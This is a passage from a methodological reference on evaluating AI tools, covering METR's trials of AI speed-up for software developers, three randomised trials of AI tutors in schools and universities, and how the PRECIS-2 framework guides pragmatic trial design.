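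Other features were less typical of ordinary work. METR recruited the developers through its professional contacts and by writing to active contributors. It paid them $150 an hour, which gave them little reason to hurry, with or without AI. The developers recorded their screens, took a short training session in Cursor and split up any task likely to last more than two hours.

Sixteen people are too few to represent developers in general, and these 16 worked where AI had the least to offer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

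- developers expected too much of AI
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions
- it lacked knowledge that contributors share but have never written down

Becker and colleagues warned readers not to extend the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

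The control condition was also artificial. Since 93% of these developers had used chatbots or similar tools before, a complete ban already meant that many of them had to work differently than usual. Early in 2025 they could accept the ban for half of their tasks without giving up much.

### A second trial that developers avoided

METR began another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Pay fell to $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and explained why it distrusted them.

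| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that AI saved time. Some posts online reported the −18% as an 18% productivity boost, and Bowley (2026) corrects this misreading in *METR's developer productivity research*. The figure covers ten people, its interval includes zero, and METR did not present it as a finding. Also, taking 18% less time per task means completing 22% more tasks per hour, not 18% more (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22).

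The change between the trials is more informative than either of the new estimates. In the first trial, the whole group took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the later trial, the returning developers took 0.82 times as long, a 31% drop in the ratio. If the two estimates are independent, the interval around that drop runs from roughly 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the ten developers who returned may have differed from the six who did not, and both the tools and the developers' skill with them had changed between the trials.

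METR gives several reasons why the data are unreliable. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial probably missed the most enthusiastic users. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The cut in pay probably made both problems worse.

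Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long ones, the average time without AI would look shorter than it should. Time had also become harder to log because developers increasingly used agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own for minutes or hours, and did something else while they waited. If a developer spends an hour on one task while an agent works on another, it is unclear how much of the hour to count toward each. Finally, some developers said that the finished work differed in quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so the recorded times did not always measure equivalent work.

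### How withheld tasks hide a gain

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are fiddly changes to old code, each taking 2 hours by hand or 1.9 hours with AI. The other four are self-contained programs, each taking 5 hours by hand or 1 hour with AI. The developer dreads writing the programs by hand and may keep some of them out of the trial. The table shows the result a very large trial would give for each choice.

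| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 15.4 | −52% |
| Six changes and one program | 17 | 12.4 | −27% |
| Six changes only | 12 | 11.4 | −5% |

Randomisation works perfectly in every row, so the trial correctly estimates the effect of AI on the tasks that enter it. But the tasks that gain most are never randomised. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate for the wrong set of tasks. The same bias arises when developers decline to take part. If one developer saves 5% and another would save 52% but declines, the trial's estimate is 5%.

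Selection pushes the estimate towards zero only if developers know which tasks would gain most from AI. Developers in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is some reason to doubt that they know this. If they withhold tasks on which AI only feels faster, the estimate will hardly change.

The data from the second trial allow a partial check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. Developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would help more, though the analysis does not give margins of error. TFD also calculates that the reduction would be about 20% if half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing,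 and the missing developers gained at least as much as the one who gained most in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not offer the result as a best guess. But if the withheld tasks were like the ones in the developer's remark about two hours and 20 hours, their gains would be far larger than any in the data, and reweighting the submitted tasks could not account for them.

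METR thinks the second trial probably gives a lower bound on the speedup, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes partly from interviews with developers, who had been badly wrong about how much AI sped them up.

### Six ways to replace the experiment

METR listed six alternatives. None of them keeps real tasks, random assignment and a willing control group all at once.

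| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More developers accept the ban and keep to it | Cost, and resemblance to an ordinary working week |
| Records of real work | Huge samples, and nobody has to give up AI | Random assignment, so keen developers and suitable tasks dominate |
| Questionnaires | Low cost, and answers from people who would refuse a trial | A measured comparison |
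| Fixed tasks set by researchers | Nobody can withhold a task | The developer's own project; people can still refuse to take part |
| Tests of agents working alone | Easy to repeat on every new model | Any evidence about how people work with them |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | Even more refusals, and precision |

The loss of precision in the last row would be severe. In the second trial, 57 developers submitted about 14 tasks each. If tasks from the same developer had an intracluster correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, and 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. Randomising tasks avoids most of this loss because it compares tasks done by the same developer.

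Paying developers more may work for a while, but the price rises as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without costs $100 if it is randomly assigned to the AI arm and $1,000 if it is assigned to the control arm.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues had already run a fixed-task experiment at Google, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). They gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide interval. Because the task was assigned, engineers could not hold back tasks on which AI would help most. But the researchers had to pick one task to represent all of an engineer's work, and they did not assume that their estimate would apply elsewhere.

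Another design avoids asking people to give up a tool by recruiting those who do not use it yet. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial, begun in March 2026, that gave 400 randomly chosen researchers two months of free access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. After six months, they had started 14% more projects based on data than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers, though six months is a short time to finish one. Among those given access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group, and the gap for analysis was 7 points. These small differences in use diluted the effect of offering the agent, as also happened with the stethoscope in TRICORDER.

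The result applies to late adopters, a shrinking group that may have the least to gain. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. Early adopters in the same study produced more research than non-adopters, but they had chosen to adopt agents and may have been more productive anyway.

### Asking people how much faster they are

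Surveys can include people who would refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about how much more valuable their work had become produced lower median answers, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

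These answers are hard to trust. Only about 2% of the people emailed replied. Respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025. METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, though among different people and with a different measure. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

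The gap between speed and value has an explanation that does not depend on anyone misjudging their work. In a note on how people change their tasks when AI makes some of them cheaper, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests in the same eight hours. There are two ways to calculate the gain in speed:

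- The old day's work would now take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would once have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours instead of 8, a gain of 50%.

The increase in value lies between these figures if the engineer divides the time sensibly. For example, if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.7, or by 41%. The range widens quickly as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same method gives 67% for the old tasks and 200% for the new ones, while value rises by 124%.

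When a survey asks people how much faster AI makes them, they may think of their new tasks, including some they would never have done by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has reduced the effort they take. A trial that asks developers to list tasks before a coin flip includes both old and new tasks, so its estimate would not measure value even if every developer cooperated fully.

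The same problem affects estimates based on work records. In another study, METR used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's sessions with Claude Code to estimate how much time the agent had saved. METR (2026) treats the estimate as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because people use an agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, asking three AI models how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each change. In the second quarter of 2026, the 41 main contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8.2% of their working days, up from 1.0% at the end of 2025. Those hours can't all be counted as time saved, because nobody would have attempted that much work in a day without AI. The models' estimates also differed widely, with the highest 2.5 times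 the lowest on a typical change.

### Where measured speed-up stands

METR appears to have published no further comparison with a no-AI arm since the second trial. Its most recent randomised study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, dropped that arm. Participants all had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for further training an AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, or 45% less time.

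Participants always had a capable AI, so they had much less reason to refuse either arm. The comparison also suits a company that already uses AI and must decide whether a newer model is worth paying for. Working without AI is no longer usual practice there, just as patients in a chatbot trial may already have their own chatbots. But the pilot covers only one task, on which progress is easy to score, and it cannot show how either model compares with no AI. Multiplying its 1.8 by the second trial's estimates would be wrong, because those estimates come from different people doing different work.

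The large company studies of 2026 have far more data but no random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and estimated that, over four months, those who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. That is plausible if the timing depended mostly on legal and security approval, but firms that expected to grow may also have adopted sooner.

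Becker and colleagues avoided counts like these, and Chen and Stratton's results support that caution. The number of finished work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Much of the extra code was held up in review, where colleagues took longer, commented more and sent more of it back. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Coding activity rose by up to 180% among developers using AI, but they started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. METR's trials timed individual tasks, including the developer's own changes after review, so they could not detect a growing backlog of code awaiting review.

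Estimates from inside AI companies are higher and harder to check. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, converts this into a gain in research output. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and code output has grown by a factor *M* while other work has not sped up, a standard economic model gives

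gain in output = *M*^β = 8^0.5, or about 2.8,

with β set at one half. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Longer code for the same function would lower the figure. Kwa estimates from the first trial that AI made developers' code 1.2 to 2.6 times as long, and a middle value of 1.8 would bring the gain down to around 2.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate compares one company's progress in models over time rather than the speed of individual developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic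 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

AI now very probably saves experienced developers time on most of their work. The second trial already suggested this with the tools of late 2025, even though it was missing some of the developers and tasks likely to benefit most. The newer model in the November pilot cut the time needed for its task by almost half. Nobody has measured how much time developers save compared with working without AI, because the developers needed for that comparison are no longer willing to work without it.

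## AI tutors in three school and university trials: one kind of tool, different results

School trials can keep the control arm that METR lost, because schools can still find classes to teach without an AI tutor. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 produced very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) found that maths scores in Sierra Leone rose by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) in classes that used Google's Gemini. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year among Tennessee pupils who practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) found that final grades at the University of Maryland were 0.37 SD lower in classes with an AI study assistant.

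### What a standard deviation of test score means

The three trials used different tests, so researchers compare their results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose a test has an average of 50 points and an SD of 15, and scores follow a bell curve. About two-thirds of pupils would then score between 35 and 65. An effect of 0.26 SD would be 0.26 × 15 = 3.9 points, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile (the middle of the group) to the 60th. A gain of 0.07 SD would move the same pupil to the 53rd percentile, and a loss of 0.37 SD to the 36th.

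An effect of 0.26 is large for education research. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 SD across randomised trials in schools, and Oreopoulos and Low put the average for human tutoring at roughly 0.3.

An effect measured in SDs depends on how much the test-takers' scores vary. In a remedial group whose scores have an SD of 10 points, the same 3.9 points would count as 0.39 SD. Converting effects into years of schooling is even less reliable. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the 0.258 SD gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which assumes that pupils normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. The number of years is high because typical progress in low- and middle-income countries is slow.

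### How the trials were set up

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit randomised | 48 classrooms in 12 schools | 53 year groups in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Participants | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Control group | Ordinary maths lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
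| How use was organised | Teachers built half of their maths lessons around it | Practice was compulsory, but consulting the tutor was not | Students could use it or ignore it |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Actual use | About 15 hours per class | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students used it at least once |
| Outcome | Maths test written for the trial | The district's regular maths test | Final course grade |
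| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

### Lessons built around Gemini

All the Sierra Leonean maths teachers had five to six hours of training before the researchers assigned their classes, so training cannot explain the difference between the arms. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, and pairs of pupils worked through it on a shared tablet or computer, starting from prompts the teacher had written. The class discussed the results afterwards. Gemini ran in a mode called Guided Learning, in which 76% of its messages contained a leading question and only 2% contained a solution.

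A monitor stationed at each school charged the devices, fixed technical problems and reported cancelled lessons. Few school systems that adopt Gemini will have such a monitor, so the trial scores lower on PRECIS-2 for organisation.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The estimate also depends on adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, because the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind. The adjustment is sensible, but without it the estimate is 0.22 SD and not statistically significant. The average also combines grade 8, where scores were about 0.35 SD higher with Gemini, and grade 7, where they were 0.08 SD lower. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, too few for a trustworthy margin of error, but their results show no sign of a benefit.

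Google and Fab AI also write that pupils gained an extra 0.016 SD for each additional hour they used Gemini. The trial cannot show this because it did not randomise the number of hours. The figure is essentially the overall effect divided by the average time spent (0.258 ÷ 15 = 0.017). Their estimate of 0.38 SD for pupils who completed the requested 12 hours comes from a similar division, by the share of pupils who did so (69%). It assumes that a pupil who completed 11 hours gained nothing.

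### A tutor that pupils seldom consulted

The Tennessee pupils already had remedial maths sessions, scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight. Pupils in the year groups assigned to the programme spent these sessions on Khan Academy exercises matched to their level. They could open Khanmigo with one click, and it offered hints and questions instead of answers.

In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

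Pupils did practise more, by about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with an earlier, non-randomised study of Khan Academy without AI and found a similar gain per hour of practice, so the extra practice could explain the whole effect. But the trial had no arm that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it cannot rule out that the tutor helped the pupils who consulted it.

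In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the website's founder, prefers to "anchor on" a larger figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. The smaller figures also cover pupils who left remedial maths as their scores improved, so they are a better guide for a district deciding whether to offer the programme. At about $15 a pupil per year, even a gain of 0.06 SD may be good value.

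### A fall in grades with hardly any use

Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o inside the university's course website and answered questions using course materials that the instructor had selected. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost wanted the assistant studied before offering it to all 40,000 students. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly gave half of them the assistant.

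Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes details from the full paper which suggest that the assistant did less tutoring than the word "tutor" implies. It gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards them, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. About 40% of the students who used the assistant used it in only one session. A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that about 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

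The 0.37 SD drop comes from comparing classes in the same course. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, with a P value below 0.10. If the P value was between 0.05 and 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 SD to zero or slightly above. The conference version's abstract includes the 0.29 SD figure, but the October abstract omits it.

Such low use makes the size of the drop hard to believe. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student into the bottom 1%. Bartanen argues that the result lacks face validity for this reason. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or the two groups of instructors differed in some other way.

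The first explanation is possible, because students might take an official assistant on the course page as a sign that AI is acceptable and rely more on ChatGPT, which both groups could use. But differences between instructors are at least as plausible, since there were only about 15 instructors in each arm. If the grades of students with the same instructor had an intracluster correlation of 0.2, the 2,379 students would provide as much information as about 140 independent ones. The margin of error would then be about plus or minus a third of an SD, though comparing similar courses should reduce it somewhat. Instructors also knew which arm they were in, and a course grade depends partly on how strictly an instructor marks.

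The 0.90 SD fall in online participation has a similar weakness. The measure counts discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, all of which depend on what the instructor sets. Students of an instructor who uses few online quizzes may look disengaged when they are not.

The provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has not yet extended the assistant to all students.

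### Why the results might differ

Chance may account for part of the difference in results. The interval for Sierra Leone includes 0.08 SD, the Tennessee estimate for the second year, so the two school trials do not clearly disagree. They also differ in so many ways that almost any of those differences could be used to explain the results. Evidence from within a trial, or from another trial that randomised the feature in question, is more useful than comparing these trials.

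**Supervised or optional use.** Differences in supervision fit the order of the results well. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini because a teacher had planned the lesson around it, while the other two groups had to seek help themselves and seldom did. But low use should produce an effect near zero, so it cannot explain a loss in Maryland. More supervision may also not be enough to raise achievement. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues randomly assigned American primary school pupils to use an AI reading tutor alone or with an adult who encouraged them. Nearly half of those assigned to use it alone never did. The adults increased use but, according to Oreopoulos and Low, did not raise achievement. Use may have remained too low to affect achievement, so this result does not rule out a benefit from the 15 hours that classes spent with Gemini.

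In a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos, Low and colleagues randomised whether pupils had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help improved accuracy on the next question. The effects on a short test a week later were positive but small and imprecisely estimated.

Gemini replaced ordinary lessons in a country where qualified teachers are scarce. In Tennessee, students without the AI tutor had small-group teaching, often with other maths software. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the two trials' results, since Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier educational software also had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. But neither trial can isolate AI's contribution. The Gemini classes also gained tablets or computers and planned pair work. A control group with the same devices and ordinary practice software would have shown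 how much those contributed.

AI tools can help students even where teaching is not weak. In the trial by Li and colleagues, instructors at 19 mostly American universities designed AI tools for their own courses, including practice tutors and simulated clients for students to question. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, then compared how much each group's exam results had changed since earlier terms. The tools raised exam scores by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

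Li and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Maryland's to their instructors' freedom to design the tools. That may be right, but their instructors had also volunteered a plan before randomisation and received regular technical help. Maryland's instructors could choose the course materials and the assistant's mode, though few changed the mode. Li and colleagues also excluded two classes that had not properly carried out their plans, which an intention-to-treat analysis would have kept. Analyses that included both classes gave similar results.

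**AI in the final assessment.** If students can use AI during an assessment, a higher score may not mean they have learned more. A tool that does their practice for them may also leave them worse prepared for an exam without it. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to guidance did not have this effect.

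Maryland's assistant mostly gave direct answers, so it could have had the same effect. If it had, homework scores should have risen, but they stayed the same or fell. Course grades can also include work done at home, where students in either arm could use other AI tools. Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams taken without AI, although they adopted this rule after registering their plan. The pupils in Sierra Leone and Tennessee almost certainly took their tests without AI, so AI use during assessment is unlikely to explain why those two trials had different results.

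In Sierra Leone, pupils who started at a higher level gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for those who began one SD above the average and 0.06 SD for those who began one SD below it. If the same was true in Tennessee, it could explain much of the smaller gain there, because all the pupils had been selected for remedial help. The comparison is imperfect because a strong pupil in rural Sierra Leone may know less maths than a weak one in Tennessee. Starting level also doesn't explain the result in Maryland, where students had already qualified for university.

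Teachers in Sierra Leone described pupils rushing to Gemini lessons, but that excitement may fade after eight weeks. The Tennessee gains were larger in the second year, but pupils also practised more that year, so the increase does not show that the novelty of an AI tutor lasts. The tests also differed: half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered topics from the weeks of the trial, which makes a short-term gain easier to detect than on a general maths test. The researchers there tested pupils only at the start and end of the trial, so they cannot tell whether the gain lasted.

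Google DeepMind, which developed Gemini, led the Sierra Leone trial, which reported the largest gain of the three. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the Tennessee trial of its tool. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the Sierra Leone test and scored it without knowing which pupils had used Gemini, which guards against biased marking. But a developer's involvement can also raise the true effect, for example through better technical support, and schools that adopt the tool later may not get the same help. A developer's interest does not always produce a favourable result, since Maryland tested an assistant it had built itself and reported a loss.

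## Designing a pragmatic AI trial: the choices compared

The three tutor trials differed in so many ways that comparing their results explains little. Their designs are easier to compare, with one another and with the trials in medicine and software, because PRECIS-2 divides every design into the same nine domains.

### Ten studies on nine domains

The scores below run from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). They are this reference's judgments, not the trial teams'. In trials outside medicine, students and developers take the place of patients. A dash means that the domain does not apply or that there is too little evidence to score it.

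| Study | Eligibility | Recruitment | Setting | Organisation | Delivery | Adherence | Follow-up | Outcome | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford symptom study | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sichuan hospital chatbot | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| EAGLE (heart tracings) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| MASAI (mammograms) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 5 | 4 | 5 |
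| TRICORDER (stethoscope) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| AI Consult, Kenya | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| METR's first trial | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 4 | – | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | 5 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Study assistant, Maryland | 5 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The columns fall into three groups. As *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* explains, the first three domains cover who takes part and where, the next three cover the intervention, and the last three cover the data. Each score depends on the decision that the study could inform. Maryland's trial ran at a single university but gets a 5 for setting because that university was deciding whether to offer the assistant to its own students. MASAI has no adherence score because Norton and colleagues advise leaving the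 domain blank when patients have nothing left to comply with after consent, as in surgery, and the same is true of women whose mammograms are read by the software.

The table has no totals. *Facing the Realities of Pragmatic Design Choices in Environmental Health Studies* notes that there is no established way to summarise the scores, and a total would let a realistic setting make up for an irrelevant outcome. A one-point difference also means little, because Neta and Johnson's raters disagreed widely.

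Six of the ten studies score 4 or 5 for follow-up, and all six took their main outcomes from routine records. The other four had to question, test or film people. The Oxford, Kenya and METR studies therefore recruited people one at a time, which is why they also score low for recruitment.

Relying on existing records limits the choice of outcome, because records mostly show what professionals did, such as prescribing a drug or entering a diagnosis. AI Consult's trial scores 4 for its outcome because staff phoned every patient. MASAI scores 4 because Swedish registries record cancers that appear between screenings. The outcome column averages 3.3. *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Cherkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 4.5 for outcomes across 57 trials. Different people rated the two sets, but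 a gap is to be expected because patients can easily report how much pain they are in, but cannot tell whether an alert to their doctor kept them out of hospital.

Four trials score 5 for adherence. In three of them (Sichuan, TRICORDER and Maryland), people had to open or pick up the tool, and they rarely did. In the fourth, in Kenya, the software ran automatically. When people must remember to use a tool, a team that wants realistic adherence should expect a diluted effect and plan a much larger trial.

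A trial can score highly and still produce an unconvincing result. Maryland's trial has the highest scores in the table, but it randomised only 30 instructors and reported an implausibly large effect.

### The decision, the people and the place

Trial planners should first write down who will use the result and for what decision. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues argue that a trial's research question makes it pragmatic and should determine its methods. Planners should also state the smallest benefit that would justify adoption, since a large trial can detect differences smaller than that.

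Realism matters more in some domains than in others. Forbes, Loudon and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the relevance of randomised trials to primary care*, interviewed 17 people who influence British general practice, including guideline developers, funders and journal editors. They cared most that the patients and setting were realistic, and wanted trials to include older people and people with several illnesses. They cared less about whether trials copied the flexibility of ordinary care, because loosely defined treatment makes it hard to know what produced the result.

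A realistic population for an AI trial also includes people who have never used a chatbot, have slow connections or write poorly in the language of the interface. Planners can reach them by recruiting through the channel where they would normally encounter the tool, such as a booking system or an invitation letter, instead of advertising for volunteers.

### The unit to randomise

Randomising individuals gives the most precision but allows contamination, while randomising groups limits contamination at a cost in precision. A short calculation shows which costs more. Let *c* be the share of the tool's effect that leaks to people in the control arm. The measured difference is then (1 − *c*) times the true one, so the trial needs 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many people. Randomising groups multiplies the number by the design effect instead. Individual randomisation therefore needs fewer people if

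*c* < 1 − 1/√(design effect).

The limit is 18% with the design effect of 1.5 that the Kenyan planners assumed, and 26% with EAGLE's 1.85. Agweyu and colleagues rejected individual randomisation because clinicians could not realistically use the AI for one patient and not the next. An officer who saw the AI's advice for half of the day's patients could easily have carried over more than 18% of its effect to the rest.

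Contamination makes the tool look less effective than it is, and a larger trial only measures that understated effect more precisely. Clustering, if the analysis accounts for it, widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate. So randomising groups is safer when planners are unsure how much contamination to expect, provided they can find enough groups. Individual randomisation is usually better for software that analyses one scan at a time, or a chatbot that each patient uses alone.

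### The control group and support for uptake

The control group should have whatever people would use if the service did not adopt the tool, which in 2026 often includes other AI systems. Researchers can ask participants in both arms the same brief question about other AI tools they used, and report how much the arms differed in practice.

Planners also have to decide how hard to encourage use. A sensible limit is the support the buyer would pay for after the trial, which might include automatic reminders but probably not a monitor in every school. In interviews by Forbes and colleagues, some guideline developers saw value in testing a well-resourced version, because a good result can persuade a health system to fund it, but clinicians doubted that the funding would follow.

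Some interviewees preferred to find adherence problems before the trial and take no special measures during it. Penda came close to this approach. Korom and colleagues report that experience with the first version of AI Consult convinced the team to fit the tool into clinicians' workflow without overloading them with alerts. A few weeks of testing in a handful of practices would probably have exposed TRICORDER's problems with phones and record systems.

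Even when a trial leaves people free to ignore a tool, automatic logs can measure uptake without prompting anyone to change their behaviour.

### Outcomes, harms and consent

The primary outcome should be the one closest to people's health, learning or finished work for which the trial is large enough to detect an effect. Trials are often too small to detect effects on the most important outcomes, as was the case for deaths and hospital admissions in Kenya. Planners can then choose an earlier outcome and explain why it should lead to the later one. For example, a diagnosis is a reasonable choice if patients who receive it usually get an effective treatment.

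Who reports the outcome also matters. Kelshiker and colleagues could not blind practices, clinicians or patients to who had the stethoscope, and few AI trials can conceal the tool from its users. Outcomes taken from records, or judged by assessors who do not know the trial arm, are therefore safer than users' own ratings. PRECIS-2 classes a central panel of experts as an explanatory feature, because ordinary care has no such panel, but a fair judgement matters more than the lower score.

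Serious harm is usually rarer than benefit, so a trial large enough to show a benefit may still miss a harm. A committee independent of the developer should therefore review individual cases as well as totals, and follow written rules for pausing the trial. The researchers need to look for harm the same way in both arms. If they read only the chatbot's transcripts, they will find its mistakes but miss those in the web pages the control group read.

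Consent requirements affect who takes part. In MASAI, where women could opt out, 0.2% did. In Kenya, where staff asked for written consent, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3.0%) refused, but asking them required research staff in every clinic. Developers in METR's second trial refused or held back tasks much more often because they stood to lose a tool they relied on. An ethics committee may waive individual consent when the risk is low and people can easily opt out, but is unlikely to do so when a chatbot advises sick people directly.

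In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) add an ethical reason for careful design. They argue that because field experiments directly affect participants, researchers have a duty to make their contribution as useful to society as possible. Researchers who run a trial too small to inform any decision fail in that duty, even if nobody is harmed.

### The analysis

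The main analysis should compare everyone by assigned arm and exclude nobody because of something that happened after randomisation. Planners should also decide in advance which characteristics to adjust for. In the Kenya trial, adjusting for patients' age and sex, the time of the visit and some other details changed the odds ratio from 0.77 to 0.72 and the P value from 0.13 to 0.07. Neither result was significant, but in a trial with a result nearer the threshold, the choice of adjustment could have determined whether it was significant.

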